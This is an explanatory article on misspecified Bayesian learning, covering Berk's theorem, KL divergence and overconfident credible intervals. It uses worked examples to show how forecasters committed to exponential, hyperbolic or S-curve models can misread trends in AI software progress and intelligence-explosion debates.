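# Misspecified learning and self-confirming beliefs about AI takeoff

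## What is a misspecified model, and what is disputed about AI takeoff?

Misspecified learning is learning from data while considering only a set of explanations that leaves out the true one. People who learn this way can grow steadily more certain of something false. If their beliefs also guide their actions, those actions affect what data they see next, and they may never discover the error. Statisticians have studied the first problem since the 1960s, and economists have since taken up the second. Both problems may arise in forecasts of artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about what will happen to the pace of AI progress once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, even though they base their arguments on largely the same charts.

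Suppose two forecasters look at an invented chart of this kind, which shows the efficiency of AI software doubling at a steady pace while developers handed more and more of their research to AI systems. The first forecaster already believes that AI contributes little to research. She takes the steady pace as confirmation, since large contributions would have made progress speed up. The second already believes that AI contributes a great deal. He reasons that new ideas have been getting harder to find, so progress would have slowed if AI had not made up the difference. Both become more confident in their opposing views.

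Neither forecaster has made a logical error. They are uncertain about whether AI's help is small or large, and about whether the rate at which ideas get harder to find is slow or fast. The steady pace of progress rules out two of the four combinations, because "large and slow" would have sped progress up and "small and fast" would have slowed it down. Suppose the first forecaster began with a probability of 3/8 on "small and slow", 1/8 on "large and fast" and 1/4 on each of the other two. Her probability that AI's help is small was then 5/8, and it rises to 3/4 once she rules out the two impossible combinations. If the second forecaster began with 1/8 on "small and slow", 3/8 on "large and fast" and 1/4 on each of the others, his probability that AI's help is small falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

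The numbers come from *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025), which uses them for two people's views on economic and immigration policy. Danenberg credits Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff with showing that one shared piece of evidence cannot drive two such people apart in this way when there is a single unknown that runs from low to high. With two unknowns it can, and the gap can persist even with endless further data of the same kind, because such data cannot distinguish between combinations of the unknowns that produce identical observations. So forecasters can draw opposite lessons from one chart without either of them having the wrong model.

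### Learning inside a model

Suppose a learner wants to know the probability that a coin lands heads. This unknown number is the *parameter*. She considers only four values for it: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. These values come from an example in Esponda and Pouzo (2026), *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. The four values and her assumption that every flip is independent and has the same odds make up her *model class*, the set of explanations she is willing to consider. Before the first flip, she gives each value a probability of one quarter, which is her *prior*.

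She then flips the coin ten times and gets five heads. The *likelihood* of a value θ is the probability of exactly these flips if θ were the true value, which is θ⁵(1−θ)⁵. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives her *posterior*, which is about 16% on 0.25, 28% on 0.3, 55% on 0.6 and less than 1% on 0.9.

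Now let the coin be fair. The true value, 0.5, is not on her list, and that makes her model *misspecified*: the class does not contain the process that generates the data. After a hundred flips with fifty heads, she puts 99.9% on 0.6. A look at the raw count might make her suspicious, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would rarely give so few, but Bayes' rule applied to her four values includes no such look. It only compares the four with one another. (The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is the general pattern, with beliefs gathering on whatever in the class lies closest to the truth, where the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

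Two milder errors can look like misspecification from outside. Someone who allows every value between 0 and 1 may still think a fair coin is biased after ten flips, because seven heads in ten is not unusual. She has too little data, and more flips will correct the error. Someone else may have the right model class but the wrong parameter, perhaps because he took 0.6 from a careless earlier study, or because, like the two forecasters, he has only data that cannot separate one value from another. He needs a better measurement or a different kind of observation. Neither remedy helps the learner with four values, because more flips make her more confident in a wrong answer, and anything else she tries with this coin can only move her from one false value to another.

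Commitment keeps her there. A *committed forecaster* gives zero prior probability to everything outside one model class, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, no data can raise that zero. In most of the theory that Esponda and Pouzo review, learners are committed in this sense and never consider that their model might be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo give two reasons why people might behave this way. People may have a bias they don't recognise, such as overconfidence, or they may deliberately settle for a model they can handle because the world is too complicated to represent. The second reason seems closer to what forecasters do. Few people who draw an exponential through a set of points believe it is exactly true, so total commitment is best read as a limiting case that real forecasters approach to different degrees.

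A little doubt may not be enough to bring people to agree. Two people who are certain how their evidence arises will agree in the long run, if the evidence can identify the unknown. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, whose result appears in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), proved that agreement can fail once each person is even slightly unsure how the evidence arises. Each then has some room to interpret the same long record differently.

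### The growth law behind the dispute

*AI takeoff* means a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research that improves AI. Much of the literature calls it an intelligence explosion. The debate centres on software, for reasons that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out: developers can put a better AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually wait on years of manufacturing and construction. Many of the models in dispute start from one equation, which their builders borrowed from the economics of innovation:

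dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, roughly the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress depends on research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The constant k sets the overall speed.

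A small rearrangement shows which combination of the exponents counts. The equation implies that A^β grows at the rate βk·R^λ, so A^β keeps a running total of research effort after allowing for duplication. If research effort grows exponentially, each doubling of cumulative research then brings λ/β doublings of software efficiency. This ratio is the *returns to research*, r, and the research organisation Forethought built its analysis around it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (The philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter differently. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r stands for 1+λ−β, which has the same threshold of 1 but generally a different value on either side of it.)

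So far R could be the work of human beings. The feedback loop closes when AI does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to A. That step is fairly safe for gains in efficiency. For gains in capability, where AI systems become better and not just cheaper to run, Chan and colleagues need the further assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, and they call it potentially questionable. Granting it, R drops out of the equation, and the growth rate of software efficiency becomes

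g = k · A^q, with q = λ − β

(the constant k includes the factor of proportionality). The outcome now depends on the sign of q, which is negative when r is below 1, zero when r equals 1 and positive when r is above 1.

Forethought illustrates each case with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. This first doubling takes two months in every case, but the cases differ in how many papers the next doubling needs.

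If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the work triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. Growth slows but never stops. If each doubling needs twice as many papers, the work and the workforce grow at the same rate, and growth is exponential. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

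| Papers needed per doubling | r | q | Months per doubling | Efficiency after 6 months | Efficiency after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 0.63 | −0.58 | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 4.8 times the start | 11 times the start |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 2, … | 8 times the start | 64 times the start |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 1.71 | 0.42 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | 28 times the start | no value after month 8 |

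The efficiency figures come from solving the growth law with the first doubling fixed at two months, so all three paths are at the same level at the end of month two.

The last row has no value because the formula becomes infinite after 8 months. The first doubling takes 2 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total. The growth law gives the same date. When q is positive, A^(−q) falls linearly and reaches zero after 1/(q·g) years, where g is the growth rate today. In the example, q is about 0.415 and g starts at about 3.6 per year, so this takes two thirds of a year. In *hyperbolic growth* like this, the growth rate rises with the level reached, and the formula becomes infinite at a finite date.

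Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency will actually become infinite. Software will run into some limit first, so the date the formula gives is better read as a time by which it must have stopped being accurate. He also notes that improvement comes in rounds, with one generation of AI helping to build the next. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, efficiency cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each round adds. Growth could still be faster than any exponential.

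In another of his examples, dA/dt is proportional to A·log(A), so software outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. This path fits none of the three cases, because when AI does the research, the growth law contains only powers of A. A forecaster who allows any value of r has therefore still ruled it out. It is also unclear how far to trust the equation at such speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than a takeoff.

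### Who expects which case

Those who have modelled the question lean slightly towards r above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that progress keeps accelerating once AI has fully automated AI research. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and produces an explosion in 49% of simulations. The developer Anthropic sounds more confident, and its essay *When AI builds itself* calls it unlikely that progress will bend into an S-curve. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios that he sees signs of progress speeding up in the coming years (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). By contrast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold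 gain in efficiency.

The exponential case has fewer defenders as an account of full automation, since r would have to equal 1 exactly. Ord, however, finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and then settle into a new and much faster exponential. Some of the apparent opposition to takeoff is actually about the effects of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms, which a person could accept with any value of r.

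Progress could still speed up sharply if r is below 1. Forethought's median guess is that software progress would become eight times faster when AI first takes over the research, and r determines whether that pace then rises or falls. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Companies would have that long to find and fix faults in systems that people were no longer building, and legislatures would have no time to pass new laws. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their oversight powers in advance, though they acknowledge that such powers are open to abuse and that delaying progress has drawbacks.

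## What does a Bayesian come to believe when every model considered is wrong?

The learner who considered four values for her coin became almost certain of 0.6 because it was the least bad of the four. Berk's theorem defines "least bad" exactly, and a later version also shows how quickly the learner becomes certain. The theorem applies to data that the learner cannot influence, such as coin flips.

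### Scoring a wrong model

Suppose a coin really lands heads with probability θ*, and a learner considers the value θ. For each outcome, divide its true probability by the probability that θ gives it, and take the natural logarithm. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of this number over the flips of the real coin:

KL(θ*‖θ) = θ* · ln(θ*/θ) + (1−θ*) · ln((1−θ*)/(1−θ))

This is the log-likelihood that the learner loses per flip, on average, by using θ instead of the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and θ is 0.6. On heads, θ does better than the truth, so the loss is negative, ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182. On tails the loss is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The average is 0.020. The average is never negative, and it is zero only if θ gives every outcome its true probability. The same definition works for test scores or growth rates, with probability densities in place of probabilities.

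The value in the model class with the smallest divergence is the *best-fit parameter*, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. It need not be the value numerically closest to the truth. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.95, then 0.95 is closer, but its divergence is 0.225, compared with 0.131 for 0.5. The divergence for 0.95 is larger because tails come up on a quarter of the flips and 0.95 gives them a probability of only 5%. Divergence also changes when the true value and the model's value are swapped. The value 0.9 has a divergence of 0.511 when the coin is fair, but 0.5 has a divergence of 0.368 when the coin lands heads 90% of the time.

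### Berk's theorem and its proof

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that belief ends up confined to the best-fit parameters. Esponda and Pouzo add a speed. Let C be any closed set of parameter values that contains no best fit, and let ρ (rho) be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest divergence in the whole class. After t observations, the posterior probability of C is at most

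L · e^(−t(ρ − error))

where L is a constant and the error shrinks to zero with probability one. Belief in any inferior value therefore dies away exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much worse it fits than the best value does.

The observations must be independent draws from one distribution. The parameter values must lie in a closed and bounded range, the likelihood must vary continuously with the parameter, and the prior must give some weight to every part of the range. The ratio between the true likelihood and the learner's must also not become too extreme, so no parameter value may assign zero likelihood to something that can happen.

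The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior probability of C as a fraction. The numerator sums prior times likelihood over the parameter values in C, and the denominator sums the same product over the whole class. Dividing every likelihood by the true probability of the data leaves the fraction unchanged. Each parameter value θ then contributes its prior weight times e^S, where S is the sum over all observations of ln(probability under θ / true probability).

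By the law of large numbers, S/t approaches its average, which is minus the KL divergence of θ. A parameter with divergence K therefore contributes roughly e^(−tK) times its prior weight. The conditions on the range and the likelihood guarantee that this holds for all parameters at once. Without that guarantee, there could always be some poor parameter value that happened to fit the data well by chance.

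Let m be the smallest divergence in the class. Because C is closed and contains no best fit, every value in it has a divergence of at least m + ρ for some ρ > 0. The numerator is then at most about e^(−t(m+ρ)). Without this gap, C could contain values with divergences arbitrarily close to m, and no single rate above m would hold for all of them.

A small numerator proves nothing if the denominator is just as small, and this is where the prior comes in. Pick a small number ε. The prior gives some positive weight w to the values whose divergence is within ε of m, so the bottom of the fraction is at least about w · e^(−t(m+ε)). Dividing one by the other leaves e^(−t(ρ−ε))/w, and ε can be as small as one likes. (Esponda and Pouzo's sketch fixes ε at half of ρ. This is enough to show that belief in C vanishes, but it gives only half the speed, and a smaller ε recovers the rest.)

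The calculation for the fair coin and the four candidate values requires only the divergence formula. The table gives the odds in favour of 0.6 when the log-odds equal their expected value. She would reach the same odds if exactly half the flips landed heads.

| Value | KL divergence per flip | Odds for 0.6 over it after 100 flips | After 500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 790 to 1 | 3 × 10^14 to 1 |
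| 0.25 | 0.144 | 230,000 to 1 | 6 × 10^26 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 2 × 10^21 to 1 | 3 × 10^106 to 1 |

A single run can stray far from these figures. The learner prefers 0.3 to 0.6 whenever fewer than about 44.7% of her flips land heads, which happens in about 14% of runs of 100 flips and about 1% of runs of 500. Berk's theorem is about the long run, and before then she may be confident of a value that isn't the best of the wrong ones she considers.

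### When two wrong values fit equally well

The theorem doesn't require a single best fit. Suppose the learner with the fair coin considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, an example that Esponda and Pouzo trace back to Berk. Both values have the same divergence from the truth. Each head triples her odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so if she starts with even odds, her odds on 0.75 are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails.

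With a fair coin, heads minus tails is a random walk with no drift, so it passes every level in both directions infinitely often. The learner therefore keeps swinging between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails. A lead of five heads gives odds of 243 to 1. After a million flips, a lead of a thousand is ordinary and gives odds with 478 digits, although only 50.05% of the flips were heads.

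She would not have expected this, because she believes the coin is one of her two kinds, and with either kind her beliefs would settle. A general theorem about martingales (sequences whose expected next value is the current one) implies that a Bayesian with any prior is certain her beliefs will converge. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, point out that her beliefs may still fail to converge when the prior excludes the true process, because the theorem holds only for the kinds of data she considers possible.

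Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found that a Bayesian can become nearly certain of one wrong model even when another fits equally well or slightly better. In their first example, the coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. After 1,000 flips, the learner is at least 99% sure of one of the two in 73% of datasets, and after a million flips in more than 99%. They then replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which fits slightly better than 0.6, so the learner must eventually settle on it. After 1,000 flips, however, the learner is still more than 99% sure of 0.6 in about 15% of datasets, and the chance of this mistake stays above 1% until after more than 11,600 flips. The problem disappears if both candidates err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do.

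Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Bayesian programs that reconstruct family trees of species from genetic data often give one tree a probability of nearly 100%, then give a different tree nearly 100% when researchers assume a different process of genetic change. The trees can't all be right. The models behind them are all simplifications, and Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing models that are almost equally wrong may be a major cause of the false certainty.

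### What the confidence is about

In the proof, m is the divergence of the best fit, and it is the only measure of how wrong the whole model class is. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving ρ, the gap between one candidate and another. The learner's confidence therefore depends on how far the best value is ahead of its rivals, and it can be far ahead even when it fits terribly.

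Two learners watch flips of the same fair coin. One considers only 0.6 and 0.3 as the probability of heads, and the other considers only 0.9 and 0.95. The second learner's best value, 0.9, has a divergence from the truth 25 times as large as that of 0.6. But her two values' divergences differ by 0.32 per flip, against 0.067 for the first learner's, so she becomes certain of her best value almost five times as fast. If either had also considered the true value, 0.5, she would have seen the problem, because after 500 flips the expected log-odds put 0.5 ahead of even 0.6 by about 27,000 to 1.

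Statisticians have found the same thing in regression models. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much the log-odds between two wrong models vary from one dataset to the next. The variation depends on how far apart the two models' best approximations are. How far each is from the truth matters only indirectly, because very wrong models have more room to differ from each other. The variation also grows when the models understate the noise in the data, which is easy to do with a smooth curve.

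They also looked at a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had received a probability of 99%. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 resamples of the data. In about a third of the resamples, one version received more than 99%, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. An economist who saw only the original dataset could not have learned this from the probabilities.

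### Estimates and error bars

Many people fit curves by maximum likelihood instead of Bayes' rule, and they face the same problem. They use no prior and choose the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under general conditions this estimate also converges when the model is wrong, and that its limit is the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. A Bayesian and a user of maximum likelihood who start with the same wrong model will therefore reach the same wrong answer.

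White noted that the limit can still be right about a particular quantity of interest even if the model is wrong in other respects. He also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification, and he supplied replacements along with tests that can reveal a wrong model. One such test compares two calculations of an estimate's precision, which should agree in large samples if the model is correct. A clear difference between them shows that the model is wrong. A committed forecaster could run this test, but Bayes' rule within her model class gives her no way to use the result.

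A Bayesian usually reports uncertainty as a *credible interval*, a range that contains the parameter with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%. If the model is correct, a 95% credible interval computed from a large sample also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this match generally fails when the model is wrong, even if the interval only has to contain the best-fit parameter. In large samples the interval is centred correctly but can be too wide or too narrow.

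In their example, a learner estimates an average from n measurements and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Her 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of her estimate. If the noise actually has a standard deviation of σ, her estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√n across datasets. With σ = 3, her "95%" intervals contain the true average only 49% of the time, and with σ = 10, only 16%. With σ = 0.5, they almost always contain it. More data shrink the interval and the typical error by the same factor, so these percentages stay the same.

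In this example the best-fit value happens to be the true average, so a wider interval would fix the problem. That would not help the learner with four values, because methods that correct the width give an accurate range only for the best-fit parameter, which may be a poor answer to the question she cares about.

### A little weight on the truth

If we add 0.5 to the four values considered for the fair coin, with a prior probability of one in a million, it gains an average of 0.0204 in log-odds on 0.6 with each flip. It starts ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, behind, so it draws level after roughly 680 flips. By 2,000 flips, the expected log-odds correspond to odds of about 5 × 10^11 to 1 in favour of 0.5. A prior probability of one in a billion billion would only delay the point where they draw level to about 2,030 flips, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against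 0.5.

The general guarantee goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. If different parameter values always imply different distributions of the data, then there is a set of values with prior probability one such that the posterior concentrates on the true value whenever the true value is in that set. Any single value with positive prior probability must be in the set, so the learner will find it if it is true.

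Critics object that the guarantee can be empty. A learner who puts all her prior on one point satisfies the theorem but learns nothing if the truth is elsewhere. Miller replies that this is a fault of the prior, and that with a sensible prior the guarantee covers almost every value in many ordinary models. He concedes that when the prior is spread over a continuum, we can't use the theorem to confirm that any particular value is among those the learner would find.

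A later theorem by Lorraine Schwartz covers the continuous case. It requires a prior that puts positive weight on every KL-divergence neighbourhood of the truth, and data that can distinguish the truth from the alternatives. In models with infinitely many parameters, a prior can appear to cover everything and still fail the first condition. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended Berk's result to wrong models of this kind under extra conditions, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case in which the posterior keeps moving from one bad model to another forever. A forecaster who uses a single growth formula with two or three adjustable numbers is in the simpler, finite-dimensional case.

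When such a forecaster cannot influence the data, and the data can separate the truth from its rivals, she stays wrong permanently only if she gave the truth zero probability at the start. The two forecasters with the chart of steady progress lacked data that could do this. Two learners may start with almost identical beliefs, one giving the truth a probability of one in a million and the other giving it zero, and end up certain of different things. But doubt helps only if it is about a specific alternative. A vague feeling that the model might be wrong doesn't imply any probabilities for the data, so Bayes' rule cannot give it more weight.

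With few observations, a prior of one in a million hardly differs in effect from a prior of zero. After 50 flips, the odds of 0.5 against 0.6 have grown on average by a factor of only about 3. A forecaster with a few dozen data points and a tiny prior on the right explanation will behave for the time being as if she had ruled it out.

### Data with a trend

The basic version of Berk's theorem assumes that observations are *independent and identically distributed*, like coin flips, meaning that each comes from the same distribution, whatever the others were. A growing quantity violates this assumption, since next year's level depends on this year's. A forecaster who believes in exponential growth might look at yearly growth rates instead, which under her model could be independent draws from one distribution. But the theorem requires the real growth rates to be independent draws from one distribution,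 and they aren't if growth is speeding up or slowing down.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to data in which each observation may depend on the whole past. He replaces the divergence per independent observation with a *divergence rate*, the long-run average log-likelihood that a hypothesis loses per unit of time. A more general property from information theory replaces the law of large numbers in ensuring that this average converges. Under further conditions, belief again concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest rate, and the others lose probability exponentially.

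Shalizi also put a limit on the learner's prediction error. In the long run, the squared Hellinger distance between her forecast of the next observation and the best possible forecast is no larger than the lowest divergence rate in her class. (Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) This is somewhat reassuring for someone who uses a slightly wrong model to forecast one step ahead, but it doesn't directly limit the error ten steps ahead, where small errors can compound.

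A learner can make excellent short-range forecasts while holding a false picture of the process. Shalizi's main example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in unbroken blocks of even length. His learner considers only hypotheses in which the next symbol depends on some fixed number of previous symbols and every transition is possible. All of these hypotheses are wrong, but those that use enough previous symbols come as close to the truth as one likes. Her belief keeps shifting toward hypotheses that use more symbols, without ever settling, and her forecasts of the next symbol become as good as they can be. Yet she always believes that a single 1 can appear between two 0s, which is impossible in this sequence.

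The extension relies on Shalizi's conditions, which tie the prior to the process that generates the data, so a learner who does not know the process cannot check them by inspecting her prior alone. Most importantly, the average loss per observation must settle to a limit for each hypothesis. Shalizi doubts that Bayesian updating can succeed at all if a hypothesis's past performance is no guide to its future performance. He also has to exclude the case in which every hypothesis has an infinite divergence rate. That case may arise with a fixed growth formula if the real trend keeps bending further away from it.

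## Does a forecaster committed to one growth curve ever settle?

A committed forecaster's beliefs can settle only if one version of her curve keeps fitting best as the record grows. When the real trend has a different shape, the best-fitting version usually changes with each year of new data. She then keeps revising the curve's parameters without doubting its shape. The forecasters below and their numbers are invented. One believes in exponential growth while the real growth rate is rising. The others expect an explosion or a plateau while real growth is exponential. None of them can influence the data.

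### A straight line through a bending trend

On a scale that counts doublings, exponential growth is a straight line. Let the real trend in year t be

a + bt + ct²

where b is the pace at the start, in doublings per year, and c is positive, so that the pace rises by 2c every year. AI models come out at even intervals, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ doublings. The forecaster knows σ and fits a straight line to all the scores from year 0 to year T.

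If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the line with the smallest KL divergence is the least-squares line. The a + bt part is already straight, so only ct² has to be approximated, and the line closest to t² over this period is Tt − T²/6. Her best-fit slope is therefore b + cT, which was the true pace in the middle of the record, but the pace today is b + 2cT.

Let b be 1 and c be 0.1. After four years she estimates 1.4 doublings per year, when the true pace is 1.8. After eight years she has raised her estimate to 1.8, but the true pace is now 2.6. Her estimate keeps rising by 0.1 a year but falls further behind the true pace. Berk's theorem doesn't guarantee that her estimate will settle, because no single slope stays the best fit.

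The gap between the trend and her line is c(t² − Tt + T²/6), and the average of its square over the record is c²T⁴/180. A line that misses by d doublings loses d²/(2σ²) in log-likelihood on average, so her KL loss per observation is

c²T⁴/(360σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the loss per observation is 0.028 after four years and 0.144 after six. Suppose an onlooker initially gives even odds to the forecaster and a rival who already knows the true curve. The onlooker's expected log-odds in the rival's favor reach 3 (odds of about 20 to 1) after about 105 models if the record covers four years, and after about 21 if it covers six. The length of the record matters much more than the number of points, because doubling the length multiplies the loss per observation by 16. If four models come out each year, the expected log-odds reach 3 after about 5.8 years.

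Real datasets are small by this measure. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits curves to 15 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, five of them from 2024 and five from 2025. In practice, a forecaster using the rival model would also have to estimate c from the same points, which would weaken the case against the line.

The forecaster may notice little at first. With four models a year, her 95% interval after four years runs from about 1.2 to 1.6 doublings per year. Two years later her estimate is 1.6, at the edge of that interval, so the change looks like an ordinary correction. After eight years her estimate is 1.8, above the upper end of her year-six interval, which was about 1.7. If growth were exponential, she would be as likely to revise her estimate down as up. A long run of upward revisions is therefore evidence against her model, but she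 cannot use it because she is committed to exponential growth.

Two reasonable habits make the bend harder to see. She may estimate the scatter from the same data, rather than know it in advance, and so mistake part of the bend for noise. After ten years she would put the scatter at 0.9 doublings instead of 0.5. Or she may fit only the most recent years, as many people do when they suspect that a trend has changed. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, gives a long-run trend and compares trends since 2023.

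A short window improves her estimate of the current pace. If she uses only the last four years, she always reports the pace of two years ago, and the lag stops growing. But her loss per observation stays at 0.028, so the sixteen models in each window give expected odds of only about 1.6 to 1 against a straight line, no matter how much the full record curves. Her belief in exponential growth persists because she keeps discarding the data that would count most against it.

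Her forecasts are worst at long range. After six years, the line she fits to the full record is only 0.6 doublings below the current trend, which is hard to tell from noise. Two years ahead it is 2.2 doublings too low, a factor of about 4.6, and four years ahead the factor is about 24. If c were negative, the same formulas would describe a forecaster who expects steady growth while progress slows, and she would keep revising her estimate downwards.

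### A singularity that keeps its distance

The next forecaster believes that software efficiency A grows at the rate g = k·A^q, with q fixed at 0.2, so he expects growth to speed up as software improves. In reality, efficiency doubles every four months and always will, so g stays at 3·ln(2), or about 2.08 per year. When he fits his formula to today's level and growth rate, it predicts that efficiency will become infinite in 1/(q·g), or about 2.4, years.

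A year later, software is eight times as efficient and the growth rate hasn't changed. His formula implied a higher rate at this level of efficiency, so he has to lower k by about a third to match the observed rate. He can explain this as a one-off, perhaps a year when good ideas were unusually scarce. But q and g are the same as before, so he again predicts a singularity in 2.4 years, and he can repeat the exercise every year and get the same answer.

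How soon he notices the error depends on how long he keeps his old forecasts. Over three months he expects 0.79 doublings and gets 0.75, a difference too small to see when the data scatter by half a doubling. Over a year he expects 3.9 and gets 3. Someone who refits the curve every quarter and looks only at the latest forecast may therefore believe his model has an excellent record.

The wait stays constant because he uses the latest growth rate. If he instead kept q fixed and matched the total growth since the start of the record, the predicted date would be about 11 months away after four years of data and under four months away after eight. The date would still move later, but more slowly than time passes, so the predicted wait would keep shrinking.

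If the forecaster instead estimates q from the data, his estimate falls towards zero, because the hyperbolic formula approaches an exponential as q approaches zero. With four models a year and scatter of half a doubling, a 95% interval around an estimate of zero reaches up to roughly 0.07 after four years and 0.02 after six. The earliest singularity consistent with the interval therefore moves from about 5 years away to about 17.

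If he insists that q is positive, he has no best-fit parameter, because for every value there is a smaller one that fits better. This is why Berk's theorem needs a closed range. If he allows q = 0, his model class contains the truth and is no longer misspecified. The practical difference is small, because either way his forecasts for the next few years become accurate, even if he still believes in a singularity at some remote date.

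### Population and the date that passed

World population provides a real test of hyperbolic forecasting. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates spanning almost two thousand years. The fitted growth rate was nearly proportional to population, so q was about 1. The fitted population became infinite late in 2026, give or take 5.5 years. They chose the exact day, Friday, 13 November, as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

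In a formula of this kind, the doubling time is proportional to the time left. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date had been stable for centuries. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If a forecaster has the right formula, her estimates should become more precise in this way while staying centred on the same date.

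Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The formula still gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). But it gives about 17 billion people for 2016, and the world today has a little over 8 billion.

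A forecaster who kept the hyperbola and updated only the growth rate would have had to move his predicted date later. In 1968 he would have expected the singularity in about 2015, and in 2020, with growth at half its peak, in about 2114. The wait doubled because growth slowed, whereas a steady growth rate would have kept it constant.

Researchers who fitted the hyperbola to long histories moved the date much less. *Hominid evolution* (2010) fitted a curve to data from before 2000 and put the divergence at about 2040. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) used data from 1700 to 2000 and got 2030. Both fits leave out the past quarter-century, when the hyperbola failed most clearly. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years, for both population and economic growth. These studies use different data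 and formulas, so their dates are not successive revisions of one forecast.

Roodman fitted a similar model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. His model includes random shocks and doesn't require growth to accelerate. The fitted model implied an explosion in 2047, give or take 16 years, and a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that output would never explode. He also compared each point in the later part of the series with the predictions of the model fitted only to earlier data. The four most recent points, all since 1990, were low relative to those predictions.

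Roodman notes that his ranges cover random shocks and uncertain parameters but not uncertainty about the structure of the model. The probability of 1 in 10^69 therefore assumes that some version of his equation is true. It is compatible with the four low points, which are evidence about whether that assumption holds. Four points are few, though, and Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so he doesn't rule out another acceleration.

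### A plateau that recedes

The last forecaster expects an S-curve, but real growth stays exponential. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic, which reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint and is almost exactly exponential well before then. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats exponential growth as a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling.

At its midpoint, an S-curve is only one doubling below the exponential it initially followed. The gap is 0.58 doublings one doubling time earlier, and 0.17 three doubling times earlier. With three doublings a year, a forecaster at the midpoint therefore gets nearly all the evidence that distinguishes the two curves from models released in the past year.

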